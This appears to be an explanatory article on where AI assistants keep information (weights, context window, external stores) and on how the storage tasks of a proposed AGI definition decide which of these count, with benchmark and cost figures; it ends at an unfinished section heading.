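# What Counts as the Assessed System When Scoring AI Memory: Weights, Context Window or External Store

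## Where can an AI system keep what it has learned?

An AI system's memory is whatever lets it use information it took in earlier. Most assistants run on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. These assistants can hold information in the numbers that make up the model, in the text the model is processing, or in a record outside the model, such as a file or a database. Anyone testing an AI system's memory has to decide which of these parts to test, and the same assistant can pass or fail the same test depending on that choice.

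### Weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input into output. The developer sets them during training, when a program runs a very large body of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Nobody enters facts one by one. A model picks up the facts it can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models. The model doesn't look these facts up when it answers. When a user asks for the capital of France, it computes a likely continuation, and the weights make "Paris" likely.

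A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Every user gets the same weights, and nothing they type changes them. The information stored in the weights therefore lasts as long as the developer keeps the model in service, though some of it goes out of date.

Changing the weights is expensive and somewhat risky. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers have moved functions out of models and into the software around them, gives the example of correcting who a country's head of state is. A developer has to retrain the model, edit the weights directly or add a further layer of training, and each can have unintended effects on other abilities. The weights can also hold only a limited number of facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory research, reports a 2024 finding by Lu and colleagues that this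 number grows in proportion to the model's size. Lu and colleagues concluded that ordinary training could hardly get all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, into a model.

### The context window

The context window is the text, images or sound that a model can read at once when it produces an answer. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic puts the limit for its current flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, calls the window a "working memory" for the model and distinguishes it from the model's training data.

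Anything that supplies text to the model can write to the context window, including the user, the company through its standing instructions, and any tool that returns a search result. The model writes to it too, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. The model can read all of this text directly because the whole window is its input.

The model itself, however, keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic describes its main programming interface as "stateless", meaning that a developer's program has to send the entire conversation again with every new message, which makes the exchange seem continuous. The earlier replies in that conversation need not have come from Claude. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation, but it expires five minutes after the last request.

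The main drawback of the context window is that every turn resends the whole conversation. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the hundredth turn sends 50,000 tokens, and the hundred turns together send about 2.5 million. When the window nears its limit, a chat product can drop the oldest text first. It can also use compaction, in which the software asks the model to summarize the conversation and replaces the original with the summary, possibly losing details. The window stops being useful when the session, one continuous exchange with a model, ends, because a new session starts with none of the earlier exchange in the context window.

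### External stores and the scaffold

An external store is a database, file or other record kept outside the weights, from which information can be loaded back into the context window. A language model cannot open a file by itself. It can output text requesting a search, but another program has to recognise the request, run the search and add the result to the model's next input. That program is the scaffold, the software around a model that writes its prompts, runs its tools and manages its stored records. Zhou and colleagues, like many engineers, call it a "harness".

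A firm may load its manuals into an external store in advance, the scaffold may log every conversation automatically, or the model may write a note for the scaffold to save. Adding an entry is quick and takes few resources. The entry stays until somebody deletes or overwrites it. Anyone with access can read and correct it, which is not easy to do with a fact spread across billions of weights.

Reading back is harder because, although a short file can go into the context window whole at the start of every session, a large store will not fit, and the scaffold has to select from it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches an external store for relevant passages and adds them to the context window before the model answers. In a common version, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar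 meanings get similar lists. It then converts each incoming question in the same way and inserts the few passages with the closest lists alongside the question. The model's weights do not change, so it can use those passages in the next session only if the search finds them again.

Each use requires a search, and the passages it returns take up tokens. The more serious weakness is that the search may choose the wrong passages, so even a store containing everything a user ever typed may not help. Zhou and colleagues point out that irrelevant records distract the model and that records the search misses are of no use to it.

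### Memory features in products

A product memory feature is an external store that a company builds into its assistant so that the assistant can recall earlier sessions. ChatGPT and Claude both have one. In ChatGPT, what writes to the store, and when, has changed over time. The first version, from April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process that composes memories from past chats without being asked. A more capable version of that process began rolling out in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's feature saves individual topics during a chat, either unprompted or when the user says "remember this", and the new entry is available from the next conversation.

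Claude and ChatGPT can also draw on old conversations directly. Claude does this with RAG, and the search appears in the chat as a tool call. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

In both products, a saved memory is stored separately from the chat that produced it and remains if the user deletes that chat. Information that ChatGPT derives from chat history is less stable because the system revises it over time. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends an explicit saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. Users can edit or delete entries and can start a chat that uses none of them. OpenAI had to cut the computing needed to serve its background process to free users about fivefold before it could start offering them the current version.

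Testers cannot tell from a product's name what memory it has. OpenAI warns that features vary by plan, region, platform and workspace, so two people who test "ChatGPT" in the same week may be testing different memory stores.

### One request in four places

On Monday a user named Ana asks an assistant to sign her formal emails "Best, Ana". A week later, in a new session, she asks for a formal email to her landlord about a broken boiler and does not mention the sign-off. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for scoring AI systems against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, includes this kind of task under the name "personalization adherence". The system has to apply a user's preference consistently and without a reminder.

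Suppose first that Ana's sign-off request exists only in the old context window. The new session's window contains the landlord request and the company's standing instructions, so the email ends with whatever closing the model predicts. Ana can get her sign-off by returning to last week's conversation and asking there, because the software then sends the old transcript again. This works only if the instruction survived any trimming or compaction. Otherwise she has to repeat it.

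With a saved note, most of the work happens on the first Monday. The model has to treat the instruction as worth keeping and write a note such as "signs formal emails 'Best, Ana'", which the scaffold has to save. A week later, the scaffold inserts the note into the context window before Ana's first message. The model must then connect the note with the task, but leave the sign-off out of a casual message to a friend. Anthropic illustrates its own feature with almost the same example, in which a user states a preference on Tuesday and the assistant has the note in its context on Thursday. The process fails if the model never wrote the note, if Ana had switched memory off, or if a later revision dropped the entry.

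With a searchable database, the difficulty moves to the second Monday. The scaffold saved the whole conversation on the first Monday, so nobody had to judge whether the instruction mattered. On the second Monday, something has to start a search even though Ana hasn't mentioned the past, and that search has to find one line about email signatures among everything else she has ever discussed. A query built from the words "landlord" and "boiler" may well return last winter's argument about the heating and miss the sign-off. If the search finds the right line, the scaffold adds it to the context window and the model proceeds as it would with a note.

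To store the instruction in updated weights, someone has to turn it into training examples between the two Mondays, perhaps a set of formal emails that end "Best, Ana", then adjust the weights on those examples and check that the model's other abilities are intact. Because one set of weights ordinarily serves millions of people, they also need a separate version for Ana, or at least a separate add-on. Otherwise strangers' emails may start going out under her name. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest something similar, a small module that keeps adjusting a model's weights in light of its experiences. On the second Monday, the landlord request alone is enough, and the scaffold has nothing to insert.

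The memory features described above work through the context window instead. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to train its general models if the user leaves that setting on, but Ana has no reason to expect this training to make a model reproduce her sign-off.

### What the model receives

Several of these cases look alike when the model writes the email. With a saved note, the model's input contains a line about the sign-off, followed by the landlord request. With a database, the input contains the same line, probably with more text around it. The input would also have contained the line if Ana had typed it herself at the start of the new session. If the complete inputs match word for word, the model runs the same computation on them, and a reader couldn't tell from the finished email where the line came from.

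The categories therefore overlap. An external store holds information between sessions, and the context window is how that information reaches the model, so a stored note is in both when the model reads it. Only information in the weights can be used without passing through the context window. A correct "Best, Ana" may depend on the model writing a useful note, the scaffold saving and inserting it, and the model then applying it to the right kind of email. This makes both correct and wrong sign-offs hard to attribute to one component.

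Some AI tests take their idea of memory from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on which tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory separates working memory, the ability to hold and use information in active attention, from long-term storage, the ability to acquire new information and keep it for later. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this distinction to AI and score storage and retrieval separately, although both come from a single combined factor in the older theory, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored zero on their storage scale.

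Psychologists designed such tests for people, and an examiner who wants to know what a person remembers can ask them to put their notebook away. It is less clear what counts as the notebook in Ana's case, because her saved note sits outside the model but the company sells the model and the note-keeping together as one assistant. A tester therefore has to define the assessed system, meaning everything whose performance the test score describes. This requires a boundary, a rule for which components belong to the assessed system and which are outside help. Ana's assistant can pass if the boundary includes the saved note, but it fails if the boundary includes only the weights and a fresh context window.

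## Why did GPT-5 score zero for storing new memories?

When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 in October 2025, they gave it none of the 10 points available for long-term memory storage. Their aim was to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the range and level of ability of a well-educated adult. They divide that ability into ten parts worth 10 points each, so a system that scored 100 would count as AGI. GPT-5 scored 57 and GPT-4, its predecessor from 2023, scored 27. (The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58, because its summary table showed 5 points for working memory where the detailed results add up to 4. Storage was zero in that version too.)

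The storage scale covers only what a system can add to its memory from recent experience, so a zero doesn't mean that GPT-5 has no long-term memory. The test scores retrieval separately, based on how readily and accurately a model accesses knowledge it already has, and GPT-5 earned 4 points out of 10 on that scale.

### The storage tasks

Of the 10 points, 4 are for associative memory (linking previously unconnected things), 3 for meaningful memory (keeping the gist of a story or event) and 3 for verbatim memory (reproducing something exactly).

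| Kind of memory | Task | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Cross-modal association | 2 | Learn the names of several cartoon aliens, then name one from its picture |
| Associative | Personalization adherence | 1 | Keep to a user's preferred email sign-off without a reminder |
| Associative | Procedural association | 1 | Learn an invented cipher by name, then encrypt a message with it |
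| Meaningful | Story recall | 1 | Read a new 3,000-word story, then explain its conflicts and motives |
| Meaningful | Movie recall | 1 | Watch a film, then answer questions about the plot |
| Meaningful | Episodic context recall | 1 | Tell a user which of two topics came up first |
| Verbatim | Short sequence recall | 1 | Reproduce a phone number or a limerick |
| Verbatim | Set recall | 1 | List 10 to 20 words in any order |
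| Verbatim | Design recall | 1 | Redraw a circuit diagram with its labels |

Some of these tasks require more than recall. In one personalization example, a user mentions now weighing 160 pounds instead of 155, with no change in height. A week later the user asks for a body mass index, and the system has to combine the new weight with the old height. Set recall is the only storage task with a numerical pass mark. The system must name at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it names must be right.

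The tasks put a gap between learning and recall, usually "48 hours' worth of experiences" and in some tasks a week's worth. Hendrycks and colleagues do not define what counts as an experience for an AI. They give the gap for the movie task as 48 hours "(equivalent)", which suggests that they care about the amount of material in the gap and would accept less than 48 hours of actual time.

After two days of doing other things, a person is no longer actively thinking about a word list. A model with no memory beyond the current session loses the list as soon as a new session starts, so it makes no difference whether the gap is two days or two minutes. The gap matters a great deal for a system that stores information between sessions, because a week of conversation adds many more entries to search through and many chances to overwrite the one it will need.

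### What the testing note rules out

A two-sentence testing note at the start of Appendix F determines the score. Hendrycks and colleagues write that all storage tests "must be conducted in a new session separate from the initial presentation of information" and that external tools, such as internet search, "must be disabled".

The paper says the tests use a new session to ensure that they measure long-term storage and not working memory. A new session is enough for that, because it empties the context window. The paper gives no separate reason for disabling tools. In a similar note on hallucinations (confident false statements), it says tools are disabled to test the model's "internal" knowledge. The storage tests are probably also meant to measure something internal, though the paper doesn't say so.

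The note leaves open whether a product memory feature is an external tool. Its only example is internet search, which differs from a saved memory because the assistant did not write the web. On a literal reading, a tester could even split a single product's memory in two, though probably no one intended that. The scaffold inserts a saved memory without any request from the model, so the saved memory might be allowed, while a search through old conversations, which appears in Claude as a tool call, would be banned.

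The testers probably switched off ChatGPT's saved memories or disregarded them, but they do not report which. GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, a setting in the ChatGPT app, and by October 2025 ChatGPT had offered saved memories for well over a year. The feature is meant to remember stated preferences, so a complete zero would be surprising if the testers had left it on and given credit for it. They expect different people to grade the same system differently and publish their own estimates, so another tester could leave the feature on and still claim to be using their definition.

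The tasks don't require a system to store anything in its weights, because they check only whether the answer is right. The paper suggests that a long-term memory "might take the form of a module", and gives a LoRA adapter as an example. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter can represent a change to the whole block as the product of a 4,096 by 8 grid and an 8 by 4,096 grid. That leaves about 65,000 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the original. An adapter that kept training on a user's conversations would carry information into the next session without putting any text in the context window. But the paper offers the module only as a possibility, and it also describes the missing memory as "a persistent, updatable store", which could be a database.

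### Why a model with fixed weights cannot pass

Under the strict reading, with product memory off, GPT-5's zero follows from the rules, so a tester hardly needs to run the tasks. Suppose the tester gives GPT-5 a seven-digit phone number, then opens a new session and asks for it. The answer depends on the model's weights and its input. The weights have not changed since training, and the input holds only the question and the company's standing instructions. Both would be the same if the tester had given a different number, so the model can only guess, with one chance in ten million of being right.

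The same argument applies to a much more capable model, as long as its weights stay fixed and nothing else carries over between sessions. The tie between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is therefore no evidence of which would use a memory better if it had one.

A few of the tasks test memory less strictly than the phone number task, because a model could pass them without remembering anything. Many models use the Oxford comma by default, so one that uses it may not have remembered the user's request for it. The film, unlike the story, doesn't have to be new, so a model could answer questions about a famous one from its training data. When a user asks whether a topic came up before, a model that guesses will be right half the time. A careful tester would also ask the same questions of a model that had never seen the material, and give credit only for the difference between the two scores.

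Some of the zeros may also have causes other than memory. Several tasks use faces, voices or whole films, and GPT-5 had trouble with such material even within one session, scoring 0 out of 2 for auditory working memory and 1 out of 4 for visual. A system that cannot retain a set of voices for a minute will not name them two days later, however good its storage is. Hendrycks and colleagues report only a single zero for each kind of memory, not results for individual tasks, so readers cannot separate these failures from the ones that a new session guarantees.

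*Continual Learning*, a blog post about the definition, treats the score as a measure of the whole field and concludes that on long-term storage "we are effectively at zero progress". That seems too strong, because GPT-5 would still score zero if a method for updating weights worked in a laboratory but no company had built it into a product. A system that reliably recalled 80% of a word list would also score zero.

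### The case against workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for a system using one of its strengths to cover for something it cannot do, such as using long context windows and searchable stores in place of storing new memories. People who use these systems for work may feel they get by quite well this way, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability" and lead people to misjudge how close AGI is. They discuss two that concern memory.

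One workaround is a long context window. A programmer can load an entire codebase into it, and the model will then behave as if it had learned the codebase. The paper argues that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention (the computation that picks out the relevant parts of its input), and fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

A rough calculation supports the claim that current context windows can't hold weeks of experience. Speech runs at about 150 words a minute, so someone who listened to it for sixteen hours a day would hear about 290,000 words in two days and a million in a week, or roughly 380,000 and 1.3 million tokens. Today's million-token windows would hold the two days but not the week, and adding images and sound would fill them much sooner. These limits reflect current engineering, however. A window ten times larger, with attention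 that stayed reliable over its whole length, would resolve most of this objection without changing the kind of memory involved.

*A Definition of AGI* bases its case against RAG less on engineering than on the claim that RAG hides two separate weaknesses. A model cannot reliably retrieve the facts already in its weights, so it looks them up. It also has no memory of its own experience that grows as it works, which the paper considers the more serious gap. The paper accepts that developers can point RAG at private documents, but still treats it as a way of fetching facts from a database and no substitute for the "holistic, integrated memory" that learning and personalization require.

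They do not explain what an integrated memory does that a good search cannot, but Ana's email sign-off suggests an answer. A search prompted by her boiler request can easily miss her sign-off preference, whereas a person who has absorbed it signs the email that way. This is a weakness of retrieval as developers commonly build it.

The storage tasks would expose this weakness. Personalization adherence requires the system to apply a preference unprompted, after a week of other material. If retrieval is no substitute for memory, a system that relies on it should fail such tasks even with its store switched on, so there would be no need to switch the store off. If the system passes, the store was a substitute for memory, at least on those tasks. A defender of the paper could answer that its examples are only samples, since it generally treats success on a particular set of questions as necessary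 but not sufficient for having an ability. A system might look up a phone number perfectly and still not learn from experience. That is fair, but it is a reason to write harder tasks, and it doesn't obviously justify removing the component that lets a system pass the existing ones.

Reynolds (2025) criticizes the scoring method on other grounds in *From Checklists to Clusters*, but he shares this view of the workarounds and says current models use them "to fake persistence".

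### Amnesia and lasting changes to the weights

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives a fuller account of what is missing. Adam Khoja co-authored the definition and Dan Hendrycks contributed to the article's drafting, so it is a reasonable guide to the thinking behind the definition, though Khoja presents the opinions as his own. The article says that current models are "frozen" after training and suffer a kind of "amnesia" because they reset with every new session. It argues that long context windows give a false impression of long-term memory and are not practical over weeks or months. It considers a dedicated solution essential, "perhaps in the form of durable weight updates".

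This comes closer to requiring storage in the weights than anything in the testing note, but the word "perhaps" still allows alternatives. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap between GPT-5 and AGI except storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. Their forecast for AGI depends heavily on that breakthrough.

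They also use both "long-term memory storage" and "continual learning" to mean the ability to keep learning after training and to change behavior lastingly as a result. The tasks are narrower. Most require a system to recall or recognize something it encountered once, and only the cipher and the other procedures, worth a single point, involve learning how to do something. None measures whether a system gets better at a job with practice, so a system could score 10 out of 10 for storage and still not learn continually in Khoja and Hiscott's sense.

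In September 2026 the technology writer Ben Thompson defined AGI as AI that learns continuously, and added that current language models do not. Reece (2026), a blogger, accepted the definition but replied that the models' memory is now so good that "it's almost indistinguishable from learning". The evidence was a folder of 7 megabytes of short text files that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had built up on Reece's computer. This is one user's untested impression, and Codex keeps those files outside the model, so Khoja and Hiscott could accept it and still give the model a zero.

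### Why allow written reasoning and ban retrieval?

Written reasoning seems to fit the definition of a capability contortion as well as retrieval does. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering and read them back from the context window as they go. A model that cannot solve a logic puzzle in one pass can often solve it this way, using its strength in reading and writing to compensate for a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues did not forbid this, and in Auto mode GPT-5 could reason at length before answering a hard question.

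The distinction between the two cannot rest on cost. Training a large model costs far more than searching a database, so a rule against costly methods would give every language model a zero on every scale.

The paper does not address this objection directly, but there is a good reply to it. A test should exclude anything that would supply what it is trying to measure. Whatever the model writes in the second session comes from the question and the weights, so the phone number won't appear however long it reasons, whereas a database could supply it. Similarly, a psychologist can let someone think aloud during a memory test but not look at their notes. The principle also fits the arithmetic tasks, where the model can work through the steps but can't use tools.

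Hendrycks and colleagues can also treat cost as evidence that a workaround will not scale, rather than as a disqualification. A developer pays for training once, however many sessions follow, but the cost of using a long context window rises with everything the system has to remember. The software resends the whole conversation at every turn, so *n* turns of *k* tokens each require processing *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, and ten times the experience costs about a hundred times as much. This argument applies to long contexts but not to RAG, which adds only a few passages to each request.

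The reply about written reasoning holds only if the reasoning disappears when the session ends. If the scaffold saves it and feeds it back, it becomes a store like any other. Something similar has already affected a prominent score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests.

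The principle separates retrieval from reasoning but not from memory, because any long-term memory supplies information from an earlier session. A LoRA adapter trained on last week's conversations would also supply the phone number, and Hendrycks and colleagues would count that as success. A tester who bans the database but allows the adapter must already have decided that the adapter belongs to the assessed system and the database does not. That decision is easy for internet search, because nobody would call the web GPT-5's memory of its conversations. It is much harder for notes that the assistant wrote about its own conversations, in a store that its maker sells as part of the product. Hendrycks and colleagues' only argument for excluding such notes is their general claim that retrieval is not integrated memory. Google DeepMind has chosen the opposite rule.

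They do allow search elsewhere in their test. Under general knowledge, a system can earn a point for current affairs by answering questions such as who the president of the United States is, and it may search for the answer. The exception is sensible, since a model with fixed weights cannot know about an election held after its training. But a person knows who the president is because they heard the news and remembered it. The current affairs task therefore lets a system use search in place of the ability to store new memories, which the storage tasks measure with search banned.

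On balance, their rule holds up against the objection about written reasoning, and the ban on internet search is well founded. But they still need to justify excluding a built-in memory feature, if they intended to exclude it.

### How much the zero matters, and what newer models score

The zero lowers GPT-5's total by at most 10 points out of 100, which may understate the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 and no storage would be severely limited, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) goes further and changes how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, whereas a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero.

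Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one-millionth to avoid that collapse. GPT-5 then scores 16% on the geometric mean, compared with 58% on the ordinary average (Fourati uses the first version's figures). The exact geometric-mean figure means little, since a floor of one-billionth would halve it. Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of means, from the ordinary one to some that penalize low scores more than the geometric mean does. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

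Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's storage score rose to 30% and nothing else changed. The ordinary average would rise by 3 points, to 61%, while the geometric mean would rise to about 55%. The more weight a measure gives to a system's weakest ability, the more its result depends on what the testing note excludes. Fourati labels this hypothetical system "GPT-6?", but the calculation is not a test of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in 2026.

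Nobody appears to have published a score for any 2026 model on these storage tasks. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's page. Fourati applied the new measure to later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 other benchmarks. In September 2026 AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that some of the proposed dimensions had no direct evaluation. If the weights of the newer models also stay fixed between sessions, they would also score zero on a task like the phone number under the strict reading of the rules. Only new tests could show how they would do with their memory features switched on.

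## Should text in the context window count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues begin their storage tasks in a new session, so a model gets no credit for what it can do with earlier text in the same session. Within a session, current models can repeat a passage from hundreds of thousands of words earlier, and some have translated a language they knew only from a grammar book in the context window.

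### How a model uses earlier text

A model uses earlier text through attention. For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, and each comparison gives a score for how relevant that earlier token is. It converts the scores into proportions that add up to one and blends the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. If *q* is the current query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of the query and key lists, the result is

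Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Suppose Ana tells the model that she signs her emails "Best, Ana" and, in the same session, asks it to write an email to her landlord. When the model reaches the end of the email, the earlier "Best, Ana" tokens get high attention scores, and their value vectors make those words likely in the output.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so they don't change as the conversation grows. The software can save them in a key-value cache and compute new ones only for new text. The model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, though. Reading *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each attention unit, so twice the text takes four times as many. (Some newer models compare only selected tokens.)

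The cache also takes up a lot of space. A model built like Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes a number, that is about 328 kilobytes per token. A text of 640,000 tokens would need about 210 gigabytes, which is more than the model's weights (140 gigabytes) and about 70,000 times the size of the text.

### How many days fit in a window

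People read about 250 words a minute. Someone who read for all 32 waking hours of two days would get through 480,000 words, or about 640,000 tokens at 0.75 words per token. A week of 16-hour days comes to 1.68 million words, or about 2.2 million tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens to about 60 to 80 English words, so the two-day total could range from 600,000 to 800,000 tokens.

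The leading models' context windows are all about the same size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million, and Google's *Long context* lists a million as standard for Gemini. A window of this size would hold two days of non-stop reading, and a week of reading would fill more than two windows.

Video is much bulkier. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could take up to three hours of it, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). If three hours fill a million-token window, the totals look like this:

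| Material | Two days (32 waking hours) | A week (112 waking hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 150 words a minute | 0.38 million tokens | 1.3 million |
| Reading, 250 words a minute | 0.64 million | 2.2 million |
| Video | 11 million | 37 million |

Still images don't help much. Anthropic allows up to 600 in a request, which over 32 hours is one every three minutes or so.

The delay in the storage tasks therefore rules out the context window for two days of video, but not for two days of text. In text tasks with a 48-hour gap, only the new-session rule excludes the context window. Without it, a tester could give a model a limerick, follow it with 48 hours' worth of reading, and ask for the limerick with everything still in the window. Even the week-long tasks might fit. If a user sent 100 messages a day, and each message and its reply took 500 tokens, the conversation would total 350,000 tokens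 in a week.

A model's context window can be smaller in a product than when developers use the model directly. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens when used directly but 500,000 in the chat app, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* A tester who relied on an open session would have to say whether they used the model directly or through the app.

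Caching has made price much less of an obstacle to using long contexts. Asking GPT-6 Astra one question about 640,000 tokens of fresh text costs about $12.80, because OpenAI doubles its rate of $10 per million tokens for prompts above 272,000 tokens. If the text is already cached, another question costs about $1.28. At the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the same text would cost about $5.12 fresh and 13 cents cached. Even with caching, the bill for a growing conversation rises faster than its length.

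### When the window fills

If the software drops the oldest text first, the model loses information strictly by age, so a phone number from the first morning is among the first things it loses.

During compaction, the model summarizes its context and keeps what it judges important, before anyone has asked the question. A summary that shrinks 900,000 tokens to 10,000 can keep the plot of a story and the user's main preferences, but it is unlikely to keep a list of 20 arbitrary words unless the model has reason to expect a test. Repeated compaction loses more. If each compaction had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 59% chance of surviving five of them.

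OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In its coding agent Codex, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" and using its own notes to improve its outputs. Because millions of tokens exceed a million-token window, a claim like this is partly about the scaffold.

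Compaction also makes it harder to say when a session ends. After compaction, the model starts from a nearly empty window containing a page of notes. A new session that opens with a saved note gives the model much the same input. A tester who accepts the first as one continuous session but rejects the second as outside help is relying on the software's labels.

### How well models use a full window

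The best models have become much better at finding a passage in a long text. OpenAI's eight-needle test hides eight near-identical requests in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce its reply to a particular one. This resembles two of the storage tasks, exact recall and remembering which of several events came first. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Two days of reading would fall in the longer range, where only the newer model comes close to reliable recall. Smaller models do worse at much shorter lengths. Google reports scores of 13.5% to 66.4% for its open Gemma models on the same kind of test at 128,000 tokens.

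Combining many parts of a text is harder for a model than searching it, so a model that can search a long text perfectly may still be unable to reason about it. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that the best models have largely saturated RULER, the standard long-context test, but have not saturated OOLONG-synth, which joins many short items into one document and asks for totals across them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested nine model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier versions, but all of them collapsed as the tasks got harder.

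Performance falls more gradually with length in some models than in others. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Some lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points. Part of Opus's drop may be unrelated to attention, because Anthropic's documentation implies a 200,000-token window, which is too small for a 256,000-token text. Models that reason before answering scored higher at every length and lost a smaller share of their score as length increased.

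Irrelevant text can lower accuracy long before the context window is full. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) padded questions with irrelevant text, up to a total of 2,048 tokens. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% at 256 tokens to 30.5% at 2,048. On questions with the answer in a single passage, it fell from 63.5% to 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance with 200 questions per test. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and does not reason before answering, so newer models may well be less affected.

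Newer results are similar, however. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that only chooses among given options. All three became less accurate as their input grew. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% on texts of around 20,000, though the questions on the longer texts were different and may have been harder. A second test varied the position of the supporting sentence, and all three models did worst when it was near the middle.

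Long texts also make models invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All were less accurate at the longer length, and most made up more answers about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of made-up answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. In a memory test, such answers would count as false memories, which the set recall task penalises.

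The attention formula suggests one reason for these declines. A token's share of attention is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a relevant token that scores 10 points above every irrelevant one gets about 22,000 times as much attention as each of them. That is 96% of the total among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 3% among 640,000, where the token would need a lead of about 16.5 points to get back to 96%. Real models have many attention units and layers, and training can produce larger leads, which may partly explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement. But distractors that resemble the right answer reduce the lead, and longer texts tend to contain more of them.

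### Learning a skill from context

A model can also learn to do something new from text in its window. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) gave models a grammar, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with all of this in its window, translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences and little from the grammatical explanations. The model may therefore have learned less from the grammar than Google's result suggests, but it still translated a language it could not have translated without the book.

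Nobody appears to have tested whether such a skill survives compaction. That probably depends on how briefly the skill can be written down. A summary can hold the rules of an invented cipher in a few lines, but a list of 2,000 words with translations, at perhaps ten tokens per entry, takes 20,000 tokens however well the model has learned it.

The closest evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT-6 Astra* that the scaffold behind the higher score preserved the model's reasoning and compacted longer conversations. That run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Learned rules can evidently survive in a scaffold that uses compaction. But because the two runs differed in both features, the comparison doesn't show how much compaction helped or hurt.

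### Whether to credit it

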